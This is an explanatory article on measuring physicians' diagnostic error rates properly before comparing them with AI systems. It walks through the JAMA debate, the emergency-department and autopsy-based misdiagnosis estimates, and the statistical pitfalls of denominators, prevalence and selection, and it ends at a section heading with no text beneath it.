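# How to establish a trustworthy human baseline before claiming that AI beats experts

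## What a human baseline is

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a task, used for comparison with an AI system. It might be the accuracy of radiologists who read the same 500 scans as a program, or the scores of lawyers who sit the same exam. A claim that AI beats experts depends on measuring both, but people often measure the human performance less carefully. In medicine, for example, doctors have long disagreed about how often they get a diagnosis wrong. Their error rate is also starting to matter to regulators. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration issued a discussion paper on whether to assess generative AI devices somewhat as examiners assess physicians, as Owens reported in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

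### The dispute over the JAMA essay

That same week, the medical journal JAMA published an opinion essay titled "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?" by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser; the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla; Neal Khosla, who runs the AI health company Curai Health; and Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow. They answer "probably yes", at least for the cognitive part of medicine. They think AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, and they think a doctor who checks the AI's work will tend to make it worse. The essay is more carefully worded than most of the headlines it produced. The medical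 reference service epocrates quotes its conclusion that all this is "unsettling but seems probable".

*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reviews studies comparing AI with physicians. In one, physicians rated Google's conversational system AMIE and other physicians across 159 simulated consultations. For drawing out the patient's complaints, AMIE received 97% favorable ratings and the physicians 50%. In another, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists scored 15.9% on a subset of 302. The argument against keeping a doctor in the loop relies on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Where AI alone outperformed people alone, adding a person lowered performance below that of the AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of their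 evidence comes from simulations, and that a few recent studies still found unaided physicians matching or beating AI.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, objected. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told WIRED that some of the cited studies were only simulations and lacked blinding, the gold standard in medical research, and that some contradicted the paper's conclusion. He gave the example of a February 2026 study in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 relayed his remarks in *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026).

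Whyte has a second objection, which is easy to confuse with the first. "Zeke may be right about the tasks," he wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted in The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. "But medicine is not a collection of tasks." His complaint about simulations and blinding concerns baselines and can be settled with evidence, but this objection is about what doctors are for, which no measurement of diagnostic accuracy can settle. Whyte does not oppose the technology. In November he told a health-industry conference that AI will not substitute for doctors but that doctors will have to accept using it, according to Southwick (2026), in *What the AMA CEO Said About AI at the HLTH USA Conference*.

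The objection to the evidence holds for some of the studies but not for others. The essay also cites a 2023 randomized trial of one narrow task, done with real patients rather than in simulation. Patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler answered their critics at more length in a reply that the physician Robert Wachter published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). They say they reviewed every article comparing physicians with AI since January 2024. They criticize an Oxford study, apparently the one Whyte had in mind, because its participants were laypeople relaying someone else's case. A participant would read that the patient had the worst headache of their life and tell the chatbot about a "bad headache". Emanuel and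 Baker-Butler argue that someone who really had that headache would describe it as the worst of their life. This is a fair criticism of the study's design, but it doesn't address Wachter's concern that patients usually do not know which details matter.

Their best counterexample is a study of 461 real patient visits in which an AI interviewed each patient and made recommendations that were rated better than the physicians' own. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticizes what appears to be the same study. The visits were virtual urgent care, mostly for respiratory and urinary complaints, and the physicians who judged the recommendations were not blinded. In 21% of cases, the AI's confidence was too low for it to recommend anything.

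If we use that last figure and assume, for illustration, that the AI is right in 90% of the cases it answers, its error rate on those cases is 10%. But it gives a correct answer for only about 71 of every 100 patients who turn up, and a doctor in the clinic has to do something about all 100.

Much of the hostile reaction was about money. Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and Curai Health, and The Medical Republic adds that a press release described the opinion piece as a "peer-reviewed study". These are good reasons to check the numbers, but they don't make the numbers wrong. Doctors were also divided. Prasad, a physician who often writes about medical evidence, found the central claim entirely possible and was surprised that anyone would disagree. Wachter accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when someone gives it a curated set of facts.

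### An error rate is a fraction

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of chances to make one. Whoever calculates it has to choose which patients to include in the denominator (all of them, only the sick ones, or only those with a confirmed diagnosis), what counts as an error, and who decides doubtful cases. Each choice can change the rate a lot, even when the doctors' skill stays the same.

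In the o3 comparison, the internists' 15.9% counts a case as correct only if the right diagnosis came first on the doctor's list. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a paper in Nature Medicine, gives 44.4% for 20 internists on 302 cases, counting the right diagnosis anywhere in the top ten. These are probably the same doctors, though the two figures may also differ in whether they could look things up. A writer could make doctors look bad or respectable by choosing which of these accurate figures to cite.

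Sometimes the denominator is missing. Emanuel and Baker-Butler, replying to Wachter, cite a published estimate that doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. To turn that count into a rate, we need the total number of diagnoses doctors made. To compare it with AI, we also need to know how an AI would have done on the same patients, and nobody has tested that.

A proper human baseline comes from people who worked on the same cases as the AI and were marked by the same rules. A published error rate comes from an earlier study, which used its own patients and its own rules. Suppose an earlier study found doctors wrong in 5% of ordinary clinic visits, and a company now finds its system wrong in 20% of a set of hospital puzzle cases. The system looks four times worse than a doctor, but the same doctors might get 60% of the puzzle cases wrong. Likewise, a system that errs on 2% of easy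 textbook cases appears to beat the 5% figure, though doctors might also err on 2% of them. Published rates are useful for judging how large the problem of diagnostic error is, but they cannot show whether doctors or the AI are better at diagnosis.

Even a measured baseline may not cover exactly the same cases as the AI's score. The o3 score covers 377 cases and the physicians' score only 302, but this mismatch cannot explain the gap between the scores. Sixty percent of 377 is about 226 correct answers. If o3 got all 75 of the extra cases right, it got 151 of the 302 shared cases right, which is 50%. If it got all 75 wrong, it got 226 of the shared cases right, or 75%. The physicians scored 15.9% on those same 302 cases.

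### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Three quantities matter most for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a particular disease. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the doctor or system flags. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it clears. Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the disease. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a prevalence of 10%, and a group of doctors has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

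| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors flag the disease | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Doctors clear the patient | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A newspaper could report any of four correct figures as these doctors' "misdiagnosis rate". The doctors are wrong about 110 of the 1,000 patients (11%). They miss 20 of the 100 sick patients (20%). Of the 830 people they clear, 20 are sick (2.4%), and of the 170 they flag, 90 are healthy (53%).

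Prevalence affects results more than people expect. If the doctors are just as skilled but the disease is rarer, so that only 10 of the 1,000 people have it, they catch 8, miss 2 and raise 99 false alarms, and 93% of the people they flag are healthy. Testing doctors in one population and an AI in another can therefore produce different shares of false alarms among the people flagged, even when the doctors and the AI are equally skilled.

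A useless program can also have a lower overall error rate than doctors. In the table above, a program that labeled every patient healthy would make 100 errors, against the doctors' 110, but it would miss every case of the disease. A comparison on a yes-or-no question should therefore give sensitivity and specificity separately.

### A few more terms

The reference standard is what a study treats as the truth when it marks answers right or wrong, such as a biopsy or the verdict of a panel of specialists. Case-mix is the make-up of a set of cases by disease, severity, difficulty and share of healthy people, and it includes prevalence.

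These studies use two groups of experts, readers and reviewers. Readers take the test, and their answers form the human baseline. Reviewers grade answers or judge whether a diagnosis was wrong. In the AMIE study, the readers were the physicians who held the consultations, and the reviewers were the physicians who rated them.

Kappa measures how far two reviewers agree beyond what chance would give. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If two reviewers each call 10% of cases errors, they would agree on 82% of cases by chance. If they agree on 90%, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

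### What a complete claim has to state

A claim that AI outperforms experts needs six parts before anyone can check it. The o3 comparison, as Medical Economics describes it, includes most of them.

| Part | What the claim must state | The o3 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model and version, with any tools it used | OpenAI's o3 |
| Experts | Who the readers were and how many | 20 internal medicine physicians |
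| Cases | Where they came from and how somebody chose them | 377 complex cases for o3, 302 of them for the physicians |
| Conditions | Time, information and permitted help | Not stated |
| Truth | The reference standard, and who applied it | The final diagnosis; graders not stated |
| Margin | The size of the gap and its uncertainty | 60% against 15.9%; uncertainty not stated |

News coverage most often leaves out the row for conditions. Participants may work closed-book, with no search or reference works, or open-book, with both. For example, in the Microsoft study that the JAMA essay cites, the physicians had no colleagues, textbooks or internet. If a study claims only that AI is "as good as" doctors, the researchers should set a non-inferiority margin beforehand, which is the largest shortfall that they will still count as no worse than experts. If they choose it after seeing the results,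 they can make almost any system pass.

The claim "AI beats doctors" leaves out the details of the comparison. The AI could be a chatbot from 2023 or a system that no hospital can buy yet. The doctors could be trainees or leading specialists, working in their own field or outside it. The cases could be sore throats or the hardest diagnostic puzzles of the decade. The claim also omits whether the doctors could look anything up, who decided which answers were correct, and whether the gap was one point or forty. The August 2026 Reason article "AI Is Already Beating Human Doctors in Medical Tests" has a similarly vague headline, but its text names the model, the two physicians and the two blinded graders in the Harvard emergency-room comparison.

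In late September, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Landi, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*, 2026). Someone would have to choose a task for the AI and the doctors before testing this claim, because being well informed is not a score on any task.

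## Why published misdiagnosis rates disagree

Estimates of diagnostic errors in the United States range from 12 million to more than 100 million a year. Estimates of the resulting deaths and permanent disabilities range from 40,000 to 4 million. Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) quote both ranges in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* and add their own estimate. Since all of these figures describe the same country, the spread must come largely from differences in which patients researchers counted, what they called an error and how hard they looked for one.

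### Clinic patients

The figure of 12 million, which Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite in defense of the JAMA essay, comes from *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014). The paper combined three earlier studies of US clinic patients. In two of them, a computer search of medical records flagged suspicious patterns, such as an unexpected return soon after a primary care visit, or a warning sign of colorectal cancer that nobody followed up. The third reviewed consecutive lung cancer cases. An error meant a missed opportunity to make a timely or correct diagnosis from the available evidence, and reviewers confirmed each error from the patient's chart. The combined rate was 5.08%, or about 12 million adults a year (HealthDay, 2014).

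Twelve million divided by 5.08% is about 236 million, roughly the whole adult population. So the 5.08% figure is a rate per adult per year, though people often quote it as a rate per visit or per diagnosis.

*Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* used much the same definition as the American studies and found missed opportunities in 4.3% of 2,057 general practice consultations in England. That is close to the American figure, but it is a rate per consultation. If every consultation carries an independent 4.3% risk, someone who sees a doctor four times a year has a 16% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.957⁴), about three times the American figure. One likely reason for the gap is that the English study sampled consultations at random, while two of the three American studies began by searching for particular warning signs and could miss errors without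 those signs.

### How two hospitals became 7.4 million errors

The best-known dispute is over emergency departments. In December 2022 the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal agency, published *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and Badihian, 2022), a review by a team at Johns Hopkins University. Its lead author, the neurologist David Newman-Toker, also led the 2023 paper. The review included 279 studies, but most covered only one disease each. Only two had looked systematically for errors across all kinds of complaints, one in patients the emergency department sent home and one in patients it admitted to the hospital.

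The first came from a university hospital in Spain, with 32,523 eligible visits over four months of 2004. In 250 cases, the patient made an unplanned return within 72 hours with the same complaint, and reviewers found that the original diagnosis had been wrong in 20% of them. Among 250 patients who had not come back, the error rate was 4%. Because returns made up only 0.8% of visits, the rate for everyone sent home is close to the second figure, at about 4.1% (0.008 × 20% + 0.992 × 4%). But the 4% figure is based on only ten misdiagnosed patients, so sampling error alone allows a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 7%.

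The second study followed 755 consecutive patients admitted to a Swiss university hospital through its emergency department, and compared the emergency diagnosis with the one at discharge. The two differed in 42% of patients. The researchers judged the difference clinically meaningful in 93 patients, or 12.3% of the 755.

The review combines these two rates into a weighted average of 5.7%. US emergency departments admit 12.4% of their patients, which would make the average slightly lower, at about 5.1% (0.876 × 4.1% + 0.124 × 12.3%). The average would reach 5.7% only if about a fifth of patients were admitted. With 130 million US visits a year, a rate of 5.7% means 7.4 million errors, and 5.1% means about 6.6 million.

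### One death among 503 patients

The review's most alarming figure, 250,000 deaths a year, comes from a single patient. In 2004, researchers in Ottawa enrolled adults in the areas of two emergency departments that treat sicker patients, and followed up 503 of them. Ten patients (2.0%) suffered preventable harm from a diagnostic error, and one of the ten died of a torn aorta that doctors recognized too late. One death in 503 patients is 0.2%, and 0.2% of 130 million visits is 260,000 deaths.

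A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data. With only one death among 503 patients, it has to be very wide. The lower limit, 0.005%, is the rate at which 503 patients would produce at least one death only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit, about 1.1%, is the rate at which they would produce one death or none only 2.5% of the time. Applied nationally, the interval is 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year. The same method would have given an estimate of zero if the Ottawa patient had survived, and about 517,000 if a second patient had died.

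Newman-Toker and colleagues report this interval in the body of the review and call it "implausibly wide". They replace it with a "plausible range" of 0.1% to 0.4%, half to double the estimate, and defend that range with three checks against other data.

- Among Medicare patients over 65 whom emergency departments sent home with a diagnosis that was not life-threatening, 0.12% died within seven days. This counts every death, though, whether or not a doctor had missed anything, and it covers only older people.
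- In the Swiss study, 8 of the 93 misdiagnosed patients died (8.6%), against 25 of the other 662 (3.8%). If misdiagnosis caused the whole difference, and only admitted patients died of it, the rate over all visits would be 0.07%. The difference amounts to four or five deaths, and some of those patients may have been both sicker and harder to diagnose.
- A death rate of 0.2% per visit would be 6.7% of all deaths within 30 days of an emergency visit, which falls within the range that autopsy studies give for hospital deaths.

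These checks show that 0.2% is possible, but they don't establish the rate to within a factor of two, because each relies on an untested assumption about cause.

The same Ottawa group ran a second study at the same two hospitals. This time they looked back through the charts of 13,495 visits, mainly for patients who had returned within seven days, and found diagnostic harm in 0.11% of visits and a death rate of 0.0074%. As in the first study, that rate is based on one death. Applied to American emergency department visits, the first study's rate gives about 260,000 deaths a year from misdiagnosis, while the second's gives about 9,600.

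The review prefers the higher figure because searches that depend on patients coming back miss many errors. The Spanish study supports this argument. If the ten errors among its non-returners are representative, 96% of all errors happened to patients who never came back. But the prospective study in Ottawa also enrolled sicker patients, so the search method may not explain the whole gap.

### What emergency physicians objected to

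Nine emergency medicine organizations signed a letter of protest the day before the review came out. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) had already asked AHRQ to delay the review. EMRA's *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022) contains four main objections, some stronger than others.

One reason the rates disagree is that studies differ on what counts as an error. An emergency physician's first job is to stabilize patients and rule out whatever might kill them soon. A doctor who excludes a heart attack and writes "chest pain" has done this job, even if a specialist finds the cause a week later. ACEP Now (2023) pointed out that the Swiss researchers had said they studied "discrepancies in diagnoses, not error". A newer Swiss study, *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal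 Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, also uses "discrepancies", on the grounds that "error" is hard to apply in practice. Newman-Toker and colleagues use the National Academy of Medicine's definition, under which a wrong diagnosis is an error whether or not anyone could have prevented it. Both approaches are coherent, but they measure different things. AI tests are usually closer to the broader definition, since they count a wrong answer as an error even if the case didn't include enough information to get it right.

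The letter also objects to the hospitals. Spain had no residency training in emergency medicine until 2011, and Switzerland still had none. ACEP Now's *An Incorrect Report on Emergency Department Diagnostic Errors* (2023) adds that the Spanish hospital was in Tenerife, that residents and doctors from outside emergency medicine saw nearly 90% of its patients, and that only 2% of patients had a CT scan. These differences are a serious problem for a claim about American emergency rooms today. They suggest that the US rate is lower, but not how much lower, and the review argues that the Spanish figure is itself too low because the researchers relied on charts alone.

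The organizations are right to object to the Canadian death, as discussed above. Their last complaint, that malpractice claims exaggerate the role of bad judgment by individual doctors, concerns the causes of errors. The 5.7% and 0.2% figures do not depend on malpractice data.

Some of the review's own advisers had warned against its national extrapolation. Jesse Pines, an emergency physician who served as a technical expert and peer reviewer, called it a "fatal flaw" and told the authors they should remove it. In *The AHRQ Diagnostic Errors Study* (2022), Pines argues that a combined rate means little when the underlying studies differ in country, period, population and definition. Hardeep Singh complained of "'convenient' extrapolations and cherry picking", though his own estimate for clinic patients also combines a few studies and scales the result up to the nation. The authors replied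 to their reviewers: "We disagree that the data are insufficient to make extrapolations." Mark Graber, another peer reviewer and a longtime researcher on diagnostic error, thought they had been honest about which studies they used and how. ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* (2023) quotes all of these exchanges.

It also quotes Jeremiah Schuur, a patient safety expert, who said that the review "doesn't pass the sniff test" because it would mean one missed diagnosis per doctor per shift, which did not match his experience of hospital case conferences. The arithmetic is about right, since 5.7% is one visit in 18. But doctors rarely learn what happened to patients who went home and did not return, so personal experience is weak evidence here.

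Newman-Toker and Robinson (2022) responded to emergency physicians on December 25, writing that they had not meant to target the specialty, that error rates were similar in other parts of medicine, and that a rate of "just 5.7 percent" reflected emergency physicians' skill. They accepted that the literature was imperfect. In a letter to the Wall Street Journal, they defended the death rate, saying that they had "triangulated data from multiple sources" before extrapolating. Kristen Panthagani, a Yale resident who had criticized them in the Journal, replied that she had already dealt with those sources, according to Freeman in *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*. Susan Peterson, an emergency physician and co-author, made the clearest concession, saying, "We need studies done in the United States" (Advisory Board, 2022). The team issued errata and an addendum in August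 2023, according to the database record for Newman-Toker and colleagues.

*Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* provides some American data, using Medicare claims to look for possible errors before emergency hospitalizations. The adjusted rate is 4.0% if researchers look back 14 days and 5.3% if they look back 30, so the longer window alone raises the rate by about a third. These figures are close to 5.7% but do not confirm it, because they cover older patients with emergency conditions and a claims record can show only that an error may have happened.

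### Counting by disease

The 2023 paper avoids the problem of averaging over visits by starting from diseases. Newman-Toker and colleagues took 15 dangerous conditions and multiplied the number of US cases of each by the share that doctors miss, and then by the share of misses that end in death or permanent disability. For stroke, 952,000 cases a year and a miss rate of 17.5% give about 166,000 missed strokes, of which about 94,000 lead to serious harm. After adding other vascular events, infections and cancers they reach 603,000 serious harms. Earlier clinical studies suggest that these three groups cause 75.8% of all serious harm from misdiagnosis, so the authors divide by 0.758 and arrive at 795,000 a year, of which about 371,000 are deaths. (This is easy to confuse with the emergency review's figure of about 370,000 *serious harms*, which includes people who survive.)

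The miss rates are better supported than those in the emergency review, with 47 source studies and more than 940,000 patients. The estimate of how often a missed diagnosis leads to harm has much weaker support. *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* (Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber, 2023) traces it to five studies in which 374 of 1,216 errors, or 30.8%, led to death or permanent disability. Two of the five were surveys that asked physicians to recall an error, and people tend to remember the errors that did the most harm. Two others selected records with warning signs of harm, which also raises the share. The fifth relied on voluntary incident reports and probably understated it. The 2023 paper then adjusts the 30.8% for each disease, using a severity weight from malpractice claims.

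Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues also doubt the case counts, because hospitals list many secondary diagnoses and a missed secondary condition is less likely to have killed or disabled the patient. Counting only principal diagnoses lowers the total to 549,000. They consider this figure probably closer to the truth and still large enough to require action.

### Hospital inpatients

Published misdiagnosis rates for inpatients range from under 1% to about 23%. A systematic review by Gunderson and colleagues (2020) counted only errors that harmed the patient and found them in under 1% of admissions. Auerbach and colleagues (2024) found errors in about 23% of patients, but studied only patients who had died in the hospital or been moved to intensive care. Missed diagnoses are one reason people end up in intensive care, so such a sample will have a far higher error rate than an ordinary ward.

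A newer study of general medical inpatients, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, falls between the two, with errors in 52 of 347 patients (15%, confidence interval 11.6% to 19.1%). Those errors harmed 43 patients, or 12.4% of the sample, which is more than ten times Gunderson's rate for what sounds like the same thing. Most of the harm was moderate or minor, and only five patients (1.4% of the sample) suffered major harm. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from how much harm an error has to cause before a reviewer records it.

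| Estimate | Patients and denominator | How researchers found errors | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | US clinic patients, per adult per year | Record searches and cancer cases, then chart review | Missed opportunity | 5.08%; 12 million adults a year |
| English general practice | 2,057 random consultations | Record review | Missed opportunity | 4.3% |
| Newman-Toker and colleagues, errors | Emergency visits in Spain and Switzerland | Chart review; comparison with discharge diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis, preventable or not | 5.7%; 7.4 million a year |
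| Newman-Toker and colleagues, deaths | 503 emergency patients in Canada | Follow-up, then chart review | Preventable death from misdiagnosis | 0.2%; 250,000 a year |
| Medicare claims | Older US patients with emergency conditions | Earlier visits in claims data | Possible error | 4.0% or 5.3%, depending on the window |
| Newman-Toker and colleagues, 2023 | US cases of dangerous diseases | Miss rates from 47 studies | Missed or late diagnosis with serious harm | 4.4% of cases in the main disease groups; 795,000 a year for all diseases |
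| Gunderson and colleagues | Hospital admissions | Systematic review | Harmful error | Under 1% |
| Auerbach and colleagues | Inpatients who died or moved to intensive care | Record review | Any diagnostic error | About 23% |
| General medical inpatients | 347 patients | Retrospective cohort | Any diagnostic error | 15% |

### A published rate beside an AI's score

None of these figures can serve as the human baseline for an AI, even where the research behind them is good. In the 2023 paper, doctors miss 11.1% of cases in its main groups of dangerous diseases, or about 1.5 million a year. Americans make more than a billion healthcare visits a year, so the same misses come to about 0.15% of visits. Suppose an AI misses 5% of the cases in a test set made up entirely of these diseases. It would look over thirty times worse than doctors if compared with the 0.15% figure, but about twice as good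 if compared with the 11.1% figure. The comparison with 11.1% is more reasonable because both rates are calculated only among sick people, but the cases still differ and neither rate counts false alarms.

A published rate also includes only the errors that somebody discovered. A test grader marks every answer, but a clinic may never learn of a wrong diagnosis if the patient recovers, goes to another hospital or dies at home. In Ottawa, a more thorough search found 18 times as many harmful errors, though the patients were somewhat sicker. Undiscovered errors alone will tend to make doctors look more accurate than they are when a clinic's error rate is compared with an AI's test score.

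Even within emergency medicine, an average like 5.7% covers very different tasks. The emergency review reports miss rates of 1.5% for heart attacks, 17% for strokes and 56% for spinal abscesses. For strokes alone, individual studies range from 2% to 40%, and the lowest figure comes from patients in stroke units or intensive care, where the clear and severe cases go. In a trial the review describes, all the patients were dizzy because of a harmless inner-ear disorder. The emergency team failed to diagnose 59 of 68 (87%), while a specialist working from a brief history and recordings of eye movements failed to diagnose 18 (26%). An AI with a 40% error rate on such patients would look far worse than the 5.7% average, far better than the emergency team and somewhat worse than the specialist. Only the last two comparisons would be informative about the AI, and only if it had assessed the same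 68 patients.

The AI literature still uses loose rates. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* multiplies a range of 5% to 20%, taken from autopsies and expert opinion, by 1.3 billion US visits to get 65 to 260 million diagnostic errors a year. The low end is more than five times Singh's 12 million. Autopsy rates describe only patients who died, so they are a poor basis for estimating errors across visits that most patients survive.

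A published rate can help a reader check whether a measured baseline is believable. The rate should come from the same disease and setting and use a similar definition of error. If the doctors in a study missed 30% of heart attacks in ordinary emergency patients, when the pooled rate is 1.5%, a reader should ask whether somebody withheld the electrocardiogram or picked only the most unusual cases. The internists in the o3 comparison failed to put the right diagnosis first in 84% of their cases. No broad estimate of error in ordinary practice is close to that, so the cases or the internists' working conditions must have been very different from those in an ordinary clinic.

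## What autopsies can and cannot say about error rates

Autopsies seem well suited to finding the wrong diagnoses that clinics never discover. A pathologist examines the organs directly and can compare the findings with the doctors' records even if the patient never came back or complained. *Autopsy Revelation* (Shojania, 2004) describes a 45-year-old man who went to an emergency department with abdominal pain. Doctors had attributed a similar attack the year before to kidney stones, and the emergency physician sent him home with the same diagnosis. His mother found him dead the next morning, and the autopsy revealed a perforated stomach ulcer.

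Autopsies also usually establish a cause of death, failing in fewer than 5% of adults by Shojania and Burton's estimate in *The Persistent Value of the Autopsy* (2004). But hospitals now perform very few autopsies, and the deaths they examine are not a random sample.

### Where "10% of deaths" comes from

The most quoted figure from this research is that diagnostic error contributes to about 10% of deaths. It appears in the concluding chapter of *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by a National Academies expert committee. Frueh (2024) repeats it at the start of *Workshop Explores the 'Opportunity and Perils' of Using AI in Medical Diagnosis*, an article about what AI could do for diagnosis.

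According to an earlier chapter of the same National Academies report, on average 10% of *autopsies* revealed a diagnostic error that *might have* affected the outcome. The last chapter changes autopsies to deaths and "might have affected" to "contribute to". The 10% is also an old figure, a statistical model's estimate for an American hospital in 1980 that autopsied about 44% of the patients who died there.

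Other organizations have also changed the figure. PSNet, a patient safety website run by AHRQ, states that about 9% of patients had a major diagnostic error that went undetected while they were alive, but the underlying studies covered only patients who died and had an autopsy. *What is Diagnostic Error?*, from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, uses a rate of major errors in 10% to 20% of autopsies to estimate 40,000 to 80,000 American deaths a year. About 850,000 people a year died in US hospitals at the time of the original research, and 10% to 20% of that is 85,000 to 170,000. The society's range must therefore rest on another assumption, perhaps that only half of these errors were fatal.

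### The 2003 review

Most of these figures go back to a 2003 systematic review by Shojania, Burton and two colleagues. They searched the literature from 1966 to April 2002 and found 53 series of autopsies that met their criteria. A "major error" meant that doctors had missed the principal underlying disease or the primary cause of death. A "class I error" was a major error where a timely diagnosis might have allowed the patient to leave the hospital alive. The median rate of major errors was 23.5% of autopsies, with a range across series of 4.1% to 49.8%. For class I errors, the median was 9.0% and the range was zero to 20.7%.

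The researchers then used logistic regression, which relates the odds of an error (deaths with an error divided by deaths without one) to several factors at once. These included the year, the country, the kind of patients and the share of deaths that went to autopsy. After adjustment for the other factors, major errors fell by 19.4% per decade (confidence interval 1.8% to 33.8%) and class I errors by 33.4% (8.4% to 51.6%), though both intervals were wide.

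The autopsy rate matters most here because it is a proxy for how selectively a hospital chooses cases. A hospital that autopsies everyone who dies there cannot pick only the puzzling cases. For a typical US hospital in 2000, the model gives a major error rate of 24.4% if the hospital autopsies 5% of its dead and 8.4% if it autopsies all of them. For class I errors, the rates are 6.7% and 4.1%.

The fall from 24.4% to 8.4% is spread over the whole range of autopsy rates, so the odds of a major error drop by about 12% for every ten-point rise in the autopsy rate. If a hospital went from autopsying 5% of deaths to 15%, its major error rate would fall only from about 24% to 22%. The same researchers can therefore call the effect of selection modest and still publish a projection in which it accounts for two-thirds of the apparent rate. The 8.4% is also an extrapolation, since very few hospitals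 autopsy every patient who dies.

The National Academies multiply 8.4% by 850,000 hospital deaths to get 71,400 deaths a year with an undetected major diagnosis. Many of those patients would have died anyway. The class I rate of 4.1% gives about 35,000 deaths in which a timely diagnosis might have helped. The closest estimate in this research for the share of deaths that diagnostic error "contributes to" is therefore about 4% of hospital deaths in 2000, not 10%. That could be too low, because the studies counted a diagnosis as correct if doctors reached it at any time before death, even too late to help.

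### Newer studies and vanishing autopsies

Most of the later reviews cover intensive care. *Clinical vs. autopsy diagnostic discrepancies in the intensive care unit* (Marcoen, Blot and colleagues, 2024) pooled 42 studies with 6,305 autopsies and found class I errors in 6.5% and major errors in 19.3%. Units with higher autopsy rates had lower error rates, as expected from selection bias. The rate of class I errors did not change over time.

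Marcoen and colleagues conclude that a higher autopsy rate does not reveal more major errors, and that doctors should therefore choose which deaths to investigate. They are right about the share of autopsies that show an error, but a hospital that autopsies more people will normally find more errors in total. Estimating the true error rate also requires autopsies of deaths that looked routine.

*Diagnostic errors in the new millennium* (2012) provides better evidence of improvement than most studies because it follows one Swiss teaching hospital over 30 years. It reports that major errors fell from 30% of autopsies to 7%, and class I errors from 16% to 2%. Over the same period the autopsy rate fell from around 90% to 54%, which should have raised the error rate if doctors kept requesting autopsies in the doubtful cases. However, the 7% comes from only 100 patients, so the true figure could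 be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

Not every hospital has done as well. *Who Is at Risk for Diagnostic Discrepancies?*, a study of 1,800 Berlin autopsies, also found that major errors declined, but they still occurred in 27.1% of cases in 2008. *Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis*, a South African series, found them in 51 of 267 records (19.1%), and 45 of those were class I.

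Autopsies have become rare. Shojania gives a US rate of under 6% for non-forensic deaths in 1994, down from 40–50% a generation earlier. *Agreement Between Clinical and Anatomopathological Diagnoses in Pediatric Intensive Care* cites national records that include forensic cases, in which the rate fell from 19.3% in 1972 to 8.5% in 2007. *Clinical diagnoses vs. autopsy findings in early deceased septic patients* gives a Dutch rate of 2.7%. When so few deaths are autopsied, even slight selection in which ones are chosen can have a large effect on the measured error rate.

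### How selection can triple an error rate

Suppose that 1,000 patients die in a hospital and that doctors made a major error in 80 of these cases, a true error rate of 8%. The doctors request autopsies in 12 of those 80 cases, because something about those 12 deaths bothered them, and in 38 of the other 920.

| | Autopsy | No autopsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major error | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| No major error | 38 | 882 | 920 |
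| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

In an invented example, a hospital autopsies 50 of its 1,000 dead (5%) and finds a major error in 12 of those 50 (24%). The example reproduces both ends of the 2003 projection.

In general, let *p* be the true error rate, *a* the chance of an autopsy when there was an error, and *b* the chance when there was none. Then:

share of autopsies with an error = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

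Here *a* is 12/80, or 15%, and *b* is 38/920, or 4.1%. Selection multiplies the odds of an error by *a*/*b*, or about 3.6. If this ratio were known, the odds found at autopsy could be divided by it to recover the true rate. But nobody knows it, because finding *a* and *b* would require knowing which of the patients without an autopsy had an error. If 24% of autopsies show an error, the true rate is 24% for a ratio of 1, about 14% for 2, 8% for 3.6 and 3% for 10.

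### Can doctors tell which autopsies will surprise them?

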